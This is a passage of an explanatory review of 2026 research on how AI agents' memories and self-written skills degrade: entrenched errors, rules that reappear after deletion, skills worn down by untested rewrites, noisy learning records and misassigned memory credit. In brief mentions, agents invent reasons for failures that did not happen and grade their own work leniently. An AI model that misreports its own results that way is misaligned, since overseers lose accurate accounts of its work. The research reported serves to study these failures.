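The BIRD store could contain a similar split. If 42% of its trusted entries are wrong, the agent might be moderately unreliable on every database, or reliable on some and almost always wrong on others. In the second case, users of a badly affected database would get much worse answers than the average suggests.

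A badly contaminated append-only store still contains correct information that a better retrieval method could find. When 90% of the records were false, four models answered correctly only 13% to 23% of the time. But when the researchers drew records eight separate times for each fact, at least one draw led to the correct answer for 63% to 75% of the facts.

### Stores that replace entries

Many memory systems update or overwrite entries, so a correct record can disappear and a wrong one can be repaired. Chen and colleagues contrast their results with those of Yang and colleagues, who analyzed a memory with a fixed set of entries that the agent updates or replaces. Yang and colleagues also measured such a memory on LifelongAgentBench and on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. In this kind of memory, the share of wrong entries settles at a steady level that doesn't depend on how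 the memory started.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that each round of updates makes 2% of the correct entries wrong and repairs 8% of the wrong ones. The two changes balance when 20% of the entries are wrong:

wrong share = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 0.20

The share of wrong entries in memory moves toward 20% from either direction, because repairs outnumber new errors when the share is higher and new errors outnumber repairs when it is lower. Once it reaches 20%, the share stays about the same, even though individual entries continue to change.

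The steady level depends heavily on the repair rate. If the agent repaired only 4% of wrong entries in each round, a third of the store would be wrong. A self-confirmation trap lowers the repair rate, because an agent that thinks its advice is correct has no reason to change it. If the agent never repaired anything, every entry would eventually become wrong.

Replacement therefore lets an agent recover from a bad start, which an append-only store often prevents, but an update can also erase the only correct record. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that deployed systems are closer to the kind of store Yang and colleagues studied than to their own.

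### General rules that return after deletion

Deleting a wrong rule may not remove the mistake, because the agent may already have followed the rule and recorded the results. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a cycle they call "error reproduction", in which a faulty rule shapes later attempts and the agent then learns a new rule with the same fault from those attempts.

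Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen searches every cabinet, then heats an egg in the microwave and completes its task. It stores a rule to search the cabinets before using the microwave. It follows the rule on later tasks, and many of those attempts succeed too. When it reviews them, it notices that the successful attempts begin with a cabinet search, and it writes another version of the rule. If someone deletes the original rule, the newer version and the recorded attempts remain.

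This can happen even when the feedback is accurate. The attempts in the example succeeded, but a correct verdict on the whole task does not show which steps were necessary.

Wang and colleagues break the process into probabilities. Let q be the chance that the agent writes a new rule from attempts that an earlier suspect rule may have influenced. Let α be the chance that the new rule is then suspect too, and η the chance that the agent stores it. The chance that a suspect rule produces a stored successor in a given round is

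q × α × η

For example, values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 give a chance of 16%. Deleting the old rule stops the agent from reading it again, but q can stay above zero while the agent keeps learning from the old attempts.

Wang and colleagues compared agents that stored their rules with agents that wrote new rules for each task and then discarded them. Storing the rules lowered success on held-out tasks in all four settings. The smallest and largest losses were both on ALFWorld, where success fell by 3.3 percentage points for Qwen3-Coder-Next and by 28.0 points for Llama-4-Scout, from 54.7% to 26.7%.

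The results of a broader comparison are less alarming than the paper's title suggests. The comparison covered three models on three benchmarks, which test household tasks, online shopping and school science.

| Contents of memory | Average success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| No memory | 40.6% |
| Rules only | 49.0% |
| Past attempts and rules | 49.3% |
| Past attempts only | 53.5% |

Agents with stored rules usually did better than agents without memory, but adding rules to a store of past attempts lowered the average by about 4 points. The drop doesn't prove that the rules were wrong, because some may have been correct but irrelevant, or may have taken up prompt space that a useful attempt could have filled.

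The researchers also looked for signs that faulty rules lead to more faulty rules. They flagged a rule if agents' success rate on held-out tasks was at least 5 percentage points lower when they retrieved the rule than when they did not. They then traced each new rule's ancestors, the earlier rules that had been in the prompt during the attempts that led to it. In most of the six settings, rules with at least one flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

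Wang and colleagues caution that this association does not show that one rule caused the other. Agents may retrieve certain rules mainly on hard tasks, which would make both the old and new rules look harmful. The paper does not report how many rules were in each group. A stronger test would be to plant a rule known to be wrong, delete it after several rounds, and check whether the agent writes it again.

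## What happens when agents rewrite their skills without new evidence

An agent's instructions can get worse even if it never accepts a wrong answer. Developers often let a model revise a stored skill to correct it, shorten it or fit it to a new project, and nobody tests the result. By default, for example, Hermes Agent edits its skills without testing the changes, as Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*. Such an agent changes a skill without having learned anything about how the skill worked, unlike an agent with an entrenched error, which has drawn a wrong conclusion from something that happened.

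Repeated revision can lead to stagnation, where more rounds bring no further improvement; drift, where the text keeps changing without becoming more useful; or decline, where the agent performs worse than before. Drift and decline often occur together.

### Thirty rewrites without a task

Guo and colleagues had six models rewrite skills that experts had written. In each of thirty rounds, a model received only the current text, a one-sentence description of the topic, and an instruction to find problems and improve the skill. It received no tasks, results or judgments. Each new version replaced the last. An agent built on the same model then used the skill, so changes that suited that model could help the agent.

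The main benchmark was SkillsBench, which has 87 tasks in fields such as finance, natural science and software engineering. In each task, the agent works through many steps and a program checks the result. The average pass rate had fallen by 7.1 percentage points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. By then, each of the six models had lost between 10.3 and 23.0 points. Only MiMo-V2.5-Pro had improved after its first rewrite, by 2.3 points, or two tasks.

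On the other two benchmarks, the model reads the skill and answers a question in a single call. Accuracy on LogicBench, a set of logic questions, fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, the same as the models scored without a skill. On MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculation questions, it fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the models' 81.1% without a skill.

Most of these figures come from one run per task, but chance does not explain the decline. GPT-5.6-Luna ran all of SkillsBench sixteen times with the original skills and sixteen times with the final rewrites. Its score had a standard deviation of about four points between runs, and it scored lower with the rewrites every time. It solved 14 tasks at least once with the original skills but never with the rewrites, while the reverse was true of only two tasks.

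### Which instructions disappear

To see what the rewrites had lost, Guo and colleagues asked each model to write ten skills from the topic sentence alone. They split the expert's skill into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code. A language-model judge checked which items also appeared in the model's own skills, and which kept their full meaning through the rewrites.

After thirty rounds, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten of the model's own skills had survived, compared with 23.1% of the items that appeared in none of them.

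Suppose an expert's skill for expense reports includes a rule to round exchange rates to four decimal places, because the company's software rejects longer numbers. A model that tidies the document might change this rule to "use accurate exchange rates". The new line is sensible and reads well, but an agent that follows it will submit reports that the software rejects. The next rewrite starts from the new line, so the model has no way to recover the original rule.

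The SkillsBench data show this one-way loss. Only 6% of the unfamiliar items lost in the first rewrite were back after thirty rounds, compared with 30% of the other lost items. A model can recreate only advice that it would have given anyway, so it can't recover facts that only the expert supplied.

Having a different model rewrite the skills would probably not help much, because models tend to lack the same knowledge. On average, 82% of the items that were unfamiliar to one model were also unfamiliar to another, compared with the 48% expected if the two sets were unrelated. When two of the GPT models used each other's final rewrites, both still did worse than with the original skills.

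Overall text similarity was a poor guide to this damage. The researchers measured each skill's distance from the model's own ten skills, on a scale where 1 means the skill is as close to those ten as they are to one another. The average distance fell from 1.37 to 1.19 in the first five rounds and was 1.22 after thirty. The pass rate on SkillsBench kept falling after the distance levelled off, possibly because a skill can lose a line that a task depends on without changing much overall.

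### Putting the lost items back

The loss of unfamiliar items could have accompanied the decline without causing it. To test this, Guo and colleagues took the skills after thirty rewrites and removed any sentences that contained a weakened or altered version of a lost item. They then made three versions, restoring the expert's original wording for the lost unfamiliar items, the other lost items, or both. The table shows average scores across the six models.

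| Benchmark | Original skill | After 30 rewrites | Other lost items restored | Unfamiliar items restored | All restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2% | 25.7% | 30.1% | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| LogicBench | 86.2% | 71.4% | 75.0% | 80.4% | 80.6% |
| MedCalc-Bench | 89.7% | 78.7% | 80.0% | 83.1% | 84.4% |

On SkillsBench, restoring the unfamiliar items recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 lost points, so losing them caused much of the decline. Restoring the familiar items recovered half as much, 4.4 points, but the models had also lost fewer of them. The published loss rates imply that about 1.8 times as many unfamiliar items were restored, so the difference in recovery does not quite show that an unfamiliar item is worth more than a familiar one.

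Two further tests suggest that unfamiliar items matter more than other items. In repeated runs with the two GPT models, restoring the lost unfamiliar items recovered about three times as much performance as restoring the other lost items, although the models had lost only about 1.6 times as many of them. The researchers also deleted about a quarter of the text from the original skills. Deleting unfamiliar items lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points, while deleting the same number of words from other items raised it by 0.6. The deletion test is weak evidence on its own, since it covered two models with one run per task, and the 4.6-point drop represents only four tasks.

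The largest losses came when the models rewrote information they could not have known from general knowledge, such as which refunds a particular airline allows. In a separate experiment, two GPT models rewrote the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop, then served customers under the rewritten policies. GPT-6.1-Sol's score fell from 72.6% to 18.9%, and GPT-5.6-Luna's fell from 64.0% to 25.6%. Restoring the policy items that were unfamiliar to the models raised the scores to 37.8% and 48.2%, respectively, while restoring the other items made almost no difference.

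Guo and colleagues also used the finding to improve skills without rewriting them. Their method, SkillDiff, puts a "FOCUS" tag on each unfamiliar item in the expert's text and adds a short note telling the agent to carry the tagged procedures, conditions and exceptions into its plan as written. All six models improved on SkillsBench, by 1.1 to 12.6 points and by 4.8 on average. Some of this gain could come from the reminder to follow the skill closely. A comparison with the same number of randomly placed tags would show how much depends on tagging the unfamiliar items.

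### Why this is an extreme case

Most agents that revise their skills have just tried to use them. Even without a grader, they have a record of the attempt, perhaps some error messages, and their own assessment of how it went. The models in this study had none of these, so their losses do not show how much ordinary self-judgement would hurt performance.

Other features of the design probably made the losses larger. The models had to look for problems in every round, whether or not the skill had any. They also had to write to a target length, so new text may have replaced old text. And they started from experts' documents, which contain more useful content that a rewrite could remove than a skill that an agent wrote for itself.

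The two GPT models could search the web while they rewrote their skills, so they had access to some outside information. When GPT-5.6-Luna rewrote the medical skills without web access, the loss grew from 4.3 to 7.0 points.

### Agents that review their own attempts

*SkillLearnBench* comes closer to deployment because the agent tries out its skill before revising it. For each of the benchmark's 20 kinds of task, the agent learns a skill from one example, and a separate agent, always Claude Sonnet 4.6, then uses that skill on all the examples. With self-feedback, the learning agent attempts the task, checks the record of its attempt for problems and revises the skill.

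With teacher feedback, a teacher who can see the expert's skill answers the agent's questions after a failed attempt, giving directions without revealing the skill itself. Unlike an agent that relies on self-feedback, this agent learns that it failed and gets guidance based on the right procedure. Comparing the two agents cannot show which of these advantages matters more.

The researchers extended both methods to four rounds on three office tasks: scheduling meetings, writing offer letters and filling in court forms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the skills. With self-feedback, accuracy rose after the first revision and then fell sharply. The skills covered no more of the expert's key points than before, and the agent's steps moved further from those of a successful attempt. With feedback from the teacher, the skills covered more of the key points early on, and accuracy rose through the fourth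 round.

The benchmark's main experiment, which used fewer rounds and six models, had less clear results. Accuracy was 31.1% with skills from self-feedback and 27.5% with skills from teacher feedback, compared with 10.2% with no skill and 74.5% with the experts' skills. The teacher helped four of the models, but two Gemini models did far worse with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 17.8% with the teacher and 38.0% with self-feedback. On the three office tasks, self-feedback averaged 53.5% and teacher feedback 30.9%. The longer experiment shows that self-revision can help at first and later do harm, but it covered only one model and three tasks, so it can't show how often this happens.

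*EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested similar methods on simulated business software. The agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5, built a library of skills in stages and then worked on held-out tasks. The table shows average pass rates and their spread.

| Source of the agent's skills | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No skills | 16.9% ± 2.5 |
| Self-feedback, one attempt at a time | 12.8% ± 2.2 |
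| Self-feedback on batches of attempts | 16.2% ± 2.4 |
| Records of attempts with accurate pass/fail verdicts | 20.0% ± 1.7 |
| Teacher feedback on batches of attempts | 22.1% ± 3.0 |

Ke and colleagues took both feedback methods from SkillLearnBench, so their teacher presumably also had reference skills to consult. With the teacher's help, the agent scored 5.2 points higher than it did without skills. When it reviewed its own attempts one at a time, it scored 4.1 points lower than without skills. Reviewing them in batches removed most of that loss but produced no gain. An agent that sees several attempts together is less likely to mistake an accidental detail of one attempt for a rule.

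The fourth row of the table suggests that accurate verdicts are useful even without a teacher, although that method differs from self-feedback in other ways. The spreads are wide, so the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain. It is also unclear how closely the agent followed its own skills. In a related test, GPT-5 opened almost none of the skills in a ready-made library.

### Stagnation with accurate feedback

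New evidence does not guarantee steady progress either. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), the agent attempted about 40 training tasks in each round, and a program accurately marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The same model that attempted the tasks then proposed up to four edits to the skill. The system tested the new version on separate validation tasks and went back to the old one if the score fell.

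The experiment had 42 runs of up to ten rounds each, with three models and five benchmarks. Of the 388 revisions the models proposed, only 55 (14%) set a new best validation score. Fifteen of the runs never improved on the skill they started with. The share of revisions that set a new best fell from 23% in the first four rounds to 8% in later rounds.

Some runs had little room to improve. GPT-5.5 began with a validation score of 96.2% on questions about scanned documents, and none of its 23 revisions beat that. In other runs, progress resumed after a long flat stretch. The researchers picked the best skill for each of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Of these skills, 11 were revisions, and six of the 11 first appeared in rounds six to nine. A few rounds without improvement therefore do not prove that an agent has stopped learning.

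The chosen skills sometimes produced very large gains, raising test scores on spreadsheet tasks by 29 to 38 points. When GPT-5.5 revised its answers several times on the same benchmark without feedback, seeing only the task and its previous answer, its score fell from 50.5% to 45.2%. A single attempt with the improved skill scored 85.8%. The skill included an instruction to reopen the saved file and check that the required cells contained values, which addressed a failure that the verdicts had revealed.

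Failures were especially informative. When the model was given failed attempts, alone or alongside successes, 16.5% of its revisions set a new best, compared with 9.1% when it was given only successes. The researchers' procedure never picked a skill from the success-only runs. In one of these, DeepSeek V4-Pro processed eight correct answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions and added an instruction to write out the full text of the chosen option instead of its letter. The validation score fell from 40.0% to 11.4%, so the system rejected the change, which an agent without that check would have kept.

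Validation is also subject to error. On one set of 49 validation questions, an unchanged skill scored anywhere from 71% to 84% across eight evaluations. With that much variation, a system can adopt a useless revision or reject a good one by chance. Of the 11 revised skills that looked best in validation, two scored below the original on the final test, one by 6.6 points.

### Large changes without improvement

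Wu, Yu and Yin (2026), in *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, offer a simple model of why repeated revision settles down. Let x_t be the draft after t rounds and x* the version towards which the model's revisions tend. Suppose that each round reduces the expected distance d between the draft and x* to a fraction ρ (rho) of what it was, and that randomness in the model's output adds at most σ (sigma). Then

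E[d(x_t, x*)] ≤ ρᵗ d(x₀, x*) + σ(1 − ρᵗ) / (1 − ρ)

The first term shrinks with every round and the second grows towards σ / (1 − ρ), so the draft ends up near x* and moves around it at random. When a language model repeatedly revised paper abstracts, the size of its changes fit this pattern with a ρ of about 0.4, so each round changed the text about 40% as much as the one before, until mostly random variation remained.

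x* is the draft that the model's own revisions lead to, and the formula does not imply that it is a good one. This is consistent with how expert skills moved towards what each model would have written by itself, although they stopped well short of it.

Wu and colleagues then gave the model outside feedback on abstracts that had settled, and measured how far the next version was from the one the model would have produced without feedback. The distance was 0.54 for feedback that targeted the abstract's actual weaknesses and 0.43 for feedback that was irrelevant to the abstract. Only the targeted feedback clearly improved the text. The irrelevant feedback changed the wording about 80% as much but had almost no effect on quality, so an agent that heavily edits its skills isn't necessarily learning.

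In a second experiment, a model revised faulty code for ten rounds without seeing the tests that the code had to pass. With generic feedback, the model changed one program substantially, but the pass rate stayed at 14%. On another program, error reports raised the average pass rate only from 40% to 52%, while the model fully repaired the code in all five runs when given an explanation of the underlying cause. The researchers chose these two bugs partly because feedback had made an interesting difference in fixing them, so the results do not show how often a good explanation is enough.

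### Which conditions produced which outcome

| What the agent learned between revisions | Test before adopting a revision? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the skill worked | No | Decline, usually from the first rewrite |
| Its own view of each attempt | No | A brief improvement, then drift and decline in one study; worse than no skills in another |
| Its own view of several attempts together | No | No gain over having no skills |
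| Comments irrelevant to the text | No | Drift |
| Accurate verdicts | Yes | Long stretches of stagnation, with some large gains |
| Guidance from a teacher with the expert's skill | No | Improvement in the four-round study and in EvoHarnessBench; mixed results across models otherwise |

New evidence seems to give an agent a chance to improve its skill, while testing seems to limit the damage from a bad revision. None of these studies varied the two separately. If Guo and colleagues had tested every rewrite and kept the old version whenever scores fell, most of their models would probably have stagnated instead of declining, because the first rewrite lowered the scores of five of the six models on SkillsBench. But such a test needs tasks with reliable verdicts, which deployed agents often lack.

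## What noise in the learning record does to the lessons

An agent can learn the wrong lesson from a correct verdict if it connects the verdict to the wrong evidence. Suppose an agent fills in two expense forms, one correctly and one without a total, and the two verdicts come back in the opposite order. The agent reads that the correct form failed, looks for a mistake in it, and may write a rule against something it did right. Similarly, if the step that caused a failure is missing from the log, the agent has to blame one of the steps it can still see.

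*When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of damage with RSE-Bench, a benchmark for agents that write their own skills. Its noise imitates cluttered workplaces and logging faults rather than deliberate attacks.

### Four kinds of noise

RSE-Bench takes its tasks from six existing benchmarks. The agent edits workbooks in SpreadsheetBench and answers questions about scanned documents in SP-DocVQA (one page) and MP-DocVQA (several pages). The other three are ALFWorld (household tasks), ContinualSkillBench, and SkillFlow, which orders its tasks so that later ones can reuse earlier skills. The agent goes through 50 training tasks three times on each benchmark. Another 30 tasks help decide which version of the skills to keep, and the final test has 80 tasks (50 for SkillFlow). Rule-based programs score every task, with no language model as judge.

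Yu and colleagues ran three learning methods. ACE adds bullets to its playbook after each pass and accepts every addition. SkillOpt makes a few edits at a time and keeps a new version only if it scores strictly higher on the 30 selection tasks. RethinkSkill, which comes from Liu and colleagues' study of repeated revision, replaces the whole skill after a pass if the new version does well enough on the selection tasks. They ran each method with GPT-5.2 and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In each run, the same model did the tasks and wrote the skills.

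The agent encounters two kinds of noise while it works. Instruction noise is extra text in the user's request, such as office background or a true but irrelevant detail. Evidence noise is extra material in the agent's surroundings, such as last year's figures next to this year's. Neither kind makes the task unsolvable or changes its correct answer.

The other two kinds of noise damage only what the agent later learns from, not the attempt itself. To create gaps in records, a program deletes about a quarter of the agent's own text and its tools' output, in random blocks of 32 characters, without marking the cuts. To create wrong pairings, a program delays some verdicts so that they arrive out of order, then attaches verdicts to attempts in order of arrival. Some attempts therefore get the genuine verdict on a different attempt from the same batch.

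If an agent learned with noise and was also tested with it, a low score could mean that the agent had learned bad rules or that noise during the test had kept it from applying good ones. Yu and colleagues therefore gave agents that had learned with noise the same clean test as agents that had learned without it. They used held-out tasks and froze the agents' skills during the test, so any difference in scores had to come from what the agents had stored, apart from chance.

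### A small loss of score and a large loss of gain

The table averages the published scores over the six combinations of method and model, with equal weight for each benchmark.

| Learning condition | Average score on the clean test | Gain | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 66.3% | | |
| Clean | 71.1% | 4.8 | 100% |
| Instruction noise | 68.3% | 2.0 | 42.1% |
| Wrong pairings | 68.0% | 1.7 | 35.5% |
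| Gaps in records | 68.0% | 1.6 | 34.4% |
| Evidence noise | 67.5% | 1.2 | 25.5% |

The agents scored 66.3% before they had learned anything. Learning raised their score to 71.1% without evidence noise, but only to 67.5% with it. The noise lowered the final score by about 5% and removed three quarters of the improvement from learning.

Of the 24 combinations of method, model and noise, 23 scored below the same method and model with clean learning. Five scored below the agent that had learned nothing, three of them by a point or more. With DeepSeek, ACE fell from 71.3% before learning to 69.3% after learning with evidence noise. With GPT-5.2, which scored 61.4% before learning, ACE fell to 59.7% after learning from records with gaps, and RethinkSkill fell to 60.4% after learning with evidence noise.

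The order of the four kinds of noise in the table means less than the size of the losses, because Yu and colleagues chose how much of each kind to add and, as they point out, the kinds do not share a scale of severity. If they had deleted half of each record instead of a quarter, gaps might well have been the most harmful kind.

SkillOpt lost much less of its gain to noise than the other methods did. Averaged over the four kinds of noise, it kept about 53%, compared with 21% for RethinkSkill and 17% for ACE. SkillOpt's strict test for new versions may have helped, but RethinkSkill also tests new versions and did little better than ACE, so the test can't be the whole explanation.

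Results on single benchmarks were erratic. On SkillFlow, SkillOpt with DeepSeek rose from 43.3% to 63.3% with clean learning but fell to 38.0% with instruction noise. On ContinualSkillBench, the same pair scored 52.1% with clean learning and 64.2% when its records had gaps. Averaging each score over three runs did not remove these swings.

### What the agents wrote down

When Yu and colleagues checked on SpreadsheetBench with DeepSeek, three of the four kinds of noise reached nearly everything the agents learned from. Instruction noise and gaps affected all 150 of ACE's learning inputs (50 tasks, three times each), and evidence noise affected 146. Wrong pairings affected only 32 of ACE's inputs (21%) and 22 of RethinkSkill's (15%), because a random delay often leaves the verdicts in their original order.

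Even so, wrong pairings erased almost all of ACE's gain there. It scored 79.6% before learning, 90.0% after clean learning and 80.0% after learning with wrong pairings, where one verdict in five was misplaced. RethinkSkill lost nothing, scoring 89.2% with wrong pairings and 88.3% without.

In one audited run, 16 of ACE's 32 wrong pairings presented a success as a failure. The agent had no way to question these pairings and generally invented a reason for the failure. After one successful spreadsheet task, it explained what had supposedly gone wrong and used that explanation to justify two additions to its playbook.

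Gaps in the records led to a different mistake, in which the agent attributed the problem to its tools. A keyword search found complaints about garbled or truncated output in 63% of ACE's reflections on spreadsheet tasks, compared with 7% when the records were complete. The output had been complete while the agent was working, and only the later copy had gaps. A rule to distrust tool output therefore warned against a problem the agent would never meet in its tasks, and took up space that could have held a rule about spreadsheets.

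According to the paper, the model that rewrites RethinkSkill's skill receives only scores, verdicts and the grader's reasons, which the deletions that create gaps in the records leave intact. Yet the diagnostics list all 150 of its inputs as affected, and RethinkSkill's average score fell with both models. If the paper's description is right, some of that fall must be chance. This discrepancy makes little difference to the overall result, because ACE and SkillOpt together kept 36% of their gain when records had gaps.

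Evidence noise led to rules that would have made sense if the noise had continued. After practising on workbooks with added distractions, ACE wrote that worksheets not named in the task were distractors and that it should not modify them. On a clean test task, it worked out the correct value but left it in a spare column instead of the main block of data. In the audited run, the agent failed 11 such tasks with skills learned from noisy evidence, though it solved them without any skills and with skills learned from clean evidence. In 7 of the 11, it had used a rule that carried traces of the noise. Yu and colleagues caution that this is only an association, since they did not rerun the tasks without those rules.

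A bad rule is also hard to remove when part of it is good. The agent cited one rule from the same run on 75 of the 80 test tasks and solved 56 of them. Deleting that rule would have removed a precaution that the agent also learned from clean tasks, along with the part that came from the distractions.

A score can stay unchanged under noise because the agent kept no lessons at all, rather than because the method resisted the noise. In one run of ACE with GPT-5.2 on SkillFlow, three of the four noisy conditions ended with the original empty playbook because no later version had done better on the selection tasks. Clean learning slightly lowered the average score on that benchmark, so an empty playbook looked at least as good as one learned from clean feedback.

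RSE-Bench tests wrong pairings of genuine verdicts, not mistaken self-judgement. Reordering the verdicts leaves the number of successes in a batch unchanged, whereas a lenient agent that grades itself mostly counts failures as successes and tends to repeat the error on similar tasks. The agents tested also had correct scores on the 30 selection tasks, and most deployed agents lack such scores. Both differences suggest that an agent that learns from its own verdicts could lose more than these agents did.

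### More practice and a stronger model

In one of several further tests of ACE on SpreadsheetBench, Yu and colleagues saved the playbook after each of the three passes and tested it on clean tasks. The noise was presumably evidence noise, though they label it only as the second kind.

| Passes through the training tasks | Clean learning | Noisy learning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 76.3% | 8.8 |
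| 2 | 86.3% | 75.0% | 11.3 |
| 3 | 90.0% | 73.8% | 16.3 |

Most of the harm from noisy feedback was present after the first pass. Further passes widened the gap between the clean and noisy playbooks, mainly because the clean one kept improving. The noisy one lost 2.5 points between the first and third passes, which is two tasks out of 80, and each condition ran only once.

Practising under noisy conditions might at least have prepared the agent for a noisy test. The next table shows that it did not.

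| Skills | Clean test | Test with instruction noise | Test with evidence noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| Learned without noise | 90.0% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Learned with instruction noise | 74.6% | 71.3% | |
| Learned with evidence noise | 74.2% | | 70.0% |

In the noisy test, the agent that had practised with the same noise scored 6.3 and 8.8 points lower than the agent that had practised without any. More surprisingly, both scored lower than an agent with no skills, so even the skills learned without noise were a handicap.

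One task suggests a reason. The cleanly learned playbook included a rule to list every worksheet and check its structure before editing anything. With this playbook, the agent finished the clean version of the task in 13 steps, but on the version with extra instructions it kept checking until it reached the 40-step limit and never submitted an answer. The agent without skills solved that version. But running out of steps explains only a minority of the failures, and all these results come from one method, one model and one benchmark.

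Noise hurt GPT-5.5 less than DeepSeek. GPT-5.5 scored 88.8% before learning and 95.0% after clean learning. After learning with noise, it scored 93.8% (instructions), 91.3% (wrong pairings), 90.0% (gaps) and 88.8% (evidence). Its largest loss was 6.3 points, compared with 15.8 for DeepSeek, and it never fell below its starting score. But it also had less to gain, and evidence noise erased its entire gain. Clean learning added only five correct tasks out of 80, so the exact share of the gain it kept under the other kinds of noise is uncertain.

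### Why ACE looked sturdier in its own test

Zhang and colleagues had already tested how bad lessons affect ACE, with much more reassuring results. On FiNER, a financial labelling benchmark, they replaced some of the Reflector's output with reflections from a model they had told to be harmful.

| Harmful reflections | Accuracy | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 100% |
| Every 100th step | 78.2% | 99% |
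| Every 25th step | 77.8% | 93% |
| Every 10th step | 77.0% | 83% |
| Every 5th step | 76.1% | 71% |
| Every step | 66.7% | −53% |

The model scored 70.7% without a playbook. ACE kept 71% of its gain when one reflection in five was harmful, but 4% on SpreadsheetBench when about one verdict in five was misplaced. Averaged over all six benchmarks and both models, ACE gained almost nothing with wrong pairings.

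The two results agree better when noise affects all or nearly all of what ACE learns from. ACE ended 4.0 points below the model without a playbook when every reflection was harmful, and 5.4 points below when evidence noise reached 97% of its inputs on SpreadsheetBench. The results differ on occasional noise, and several differences between the experiments could explain this.

One difference between the two tests is the quality of the remaining feedback. In the FiNER test, the Reflector had the correct answers for the other four in every five steps, so most of its lessons were probably good enough to outweigh or contradict the bad ones. In RSE-Bench, ACE worked from the grader's feedback, which on spreadsheets is essentially whether every required cell matches, so it had less information to counter a false failure.

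Zhang and colleagues also updated the playbook after every example, so a harmful bullet added at one step could be tagged as harmful at the next. Yu and colleagues followed each method's published code, and their version of ACE updated the playbook only once per pass. The Curator received 50 reflections at once and could turn a few false failures into a general claim about the whole batch. Their version also left out an optional component that merges similar bullets and can filter out those marked as harmful. Zhang and colleagues describe that component as ACE's first defence against noise, but they did not test how much it contributed to these results.

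The tasks may matter as much as the software. A FiNER lesson often concerns a single category, so a wrong lesson should affect only questions about that category. A rule about how to approach a workbook can affect nearly every task, like the one cited on 75 of 80 tasks.

The FiNER figures may be less precise than their smooth decline makes them appear. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, changing how readily ACE merged similar bullets moved its accuracy between 73.9% and 78.6%, a range about twice the loss from making one reflection in five harmful. Testing both kinds of noise on the same tasks with the same version of ACE would show how much of the difference comes from the noise itself, but nobody has done this yet.

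### Credit for the wrong memory

A verdict can also belong to the right attempt and still end up supporting the wrong memory. Some systems give each stored entry a score and prefer high-scoring entries in later searches. MemRL, for example, updates the score Q of every entry it retrieved for a task:

new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the result (1 for success and 0 for failure) and α sets how far one result moves the score. If the agent retrieves three entries and succeeds, all three get credit, including any it ignored.

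Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, call the harmful version of this a memory-reward trap. Let μ be the average result on tasks for which the agent retrieves an entry. Let v₁ be the average result if someone deliberately added the entry to the prompt, and v₀ the average if they left it out, with everything else the same. The entry's real contribution is v₁ − v₀. It is in a trap when

v₁ − v₀ ≤ 0 and μ > v₀

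so it contributes nothing, or does harm, but appears alongside better results than the agent would get without it.

Suppose a customer-service agent has a note reminding it to thank the customer. The agent completes 60% of requests with or without the note, so v₁ and v₀ are both 0.6. But the search mostly returns the note for refund requests, along with a very good guide to refunds, and the agent completes 80% of those requests. The useless note's score therefore approaches 0.8.

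More experience does not correct the score. If the score is a plain average over n retrievals, and σ² is the variance of the results, its expected squared error as an estimate of v₁ is

(μ − v₁)² + σ²/n

For the thank-you note, σ² is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The error is 0.04 + 0.016 after 10 retrievals and 0.04 + 0.00016 after 1,000. The second term, which comes from chance, almost disappears, but the first stays at 0.04, so more retrievals only make the agent surer of a wrong number.

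Yang and colleagues tested this on operating-system tasks from LifelongAgentBench, starting with a store in which 10% of the entries were noisy. They compared MemRL with a version that deliberately tries rarely used entries, a common remedy when a system has too little data on most of its options. They also tested RoMeRL, their own fixed-size memory, which keeps at most two successful and two failed attempts per task.

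| Method | Times a noisy entry's score rose, on average | Noisy share of the store after ten rounds | Tasks solved in round ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemRL | 3.7 | 1.02% | 79.2% |
| MemRL, trying rarely used entries | 7.2 | 1.20% | 78.4% |
| RoMeRL | 2.4 | 0.15% | 82.0% |

Trying more entries nearly doubled the undeserved credit, because more useless entries happened to be present when the agent succeeded. This changed performance by less than one point.

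RoMeRL reduced the undeserved credit but did not eliminate its cause, which is that every retrieved entry receives the result of the whole task. Its small store has less room for useless entries, but a new entry starts with the score of the one it replaces, so it can inherit undeserved credit until later results correct the score. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that whole-task results cannot fully show which memory helped. Finding out would require paired runs of the same task, with and without the entry.

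## What users' reactions can and cannot teach an agent

In RSE-Bench, researchers decided how much noise to add to the feedback. Deployed agents cannot control how noisy their users' feedback is. Users react to few attempts, and often for reasons that have little to do with whether the attempt was correct.

### What each reaction measures

| Reaction | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
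| Thumbs-up or praise | The user liked the answer | The user may have missed an error, or may simply enjoy agreement |
| Thumbs-down | The user was dissatisfied | The answer may be correct but unwelcome, and a click gives no reason |
| Correction | What the user wants instead | The user may be mistaken or may have changed their mind |
| Rephrased request | The first answer did not meet the user's need | The first request may have been unclear |
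| Accepted edit | The edit looked good enough at that moment | The user may repair or delete it an hour later |
| Reverted edit | The user no longer wants the edit | The plan may have changed, not the quality of the edit |
| Silence | Very little | The user may be satisfied, busy, unaware of an error, or gone |

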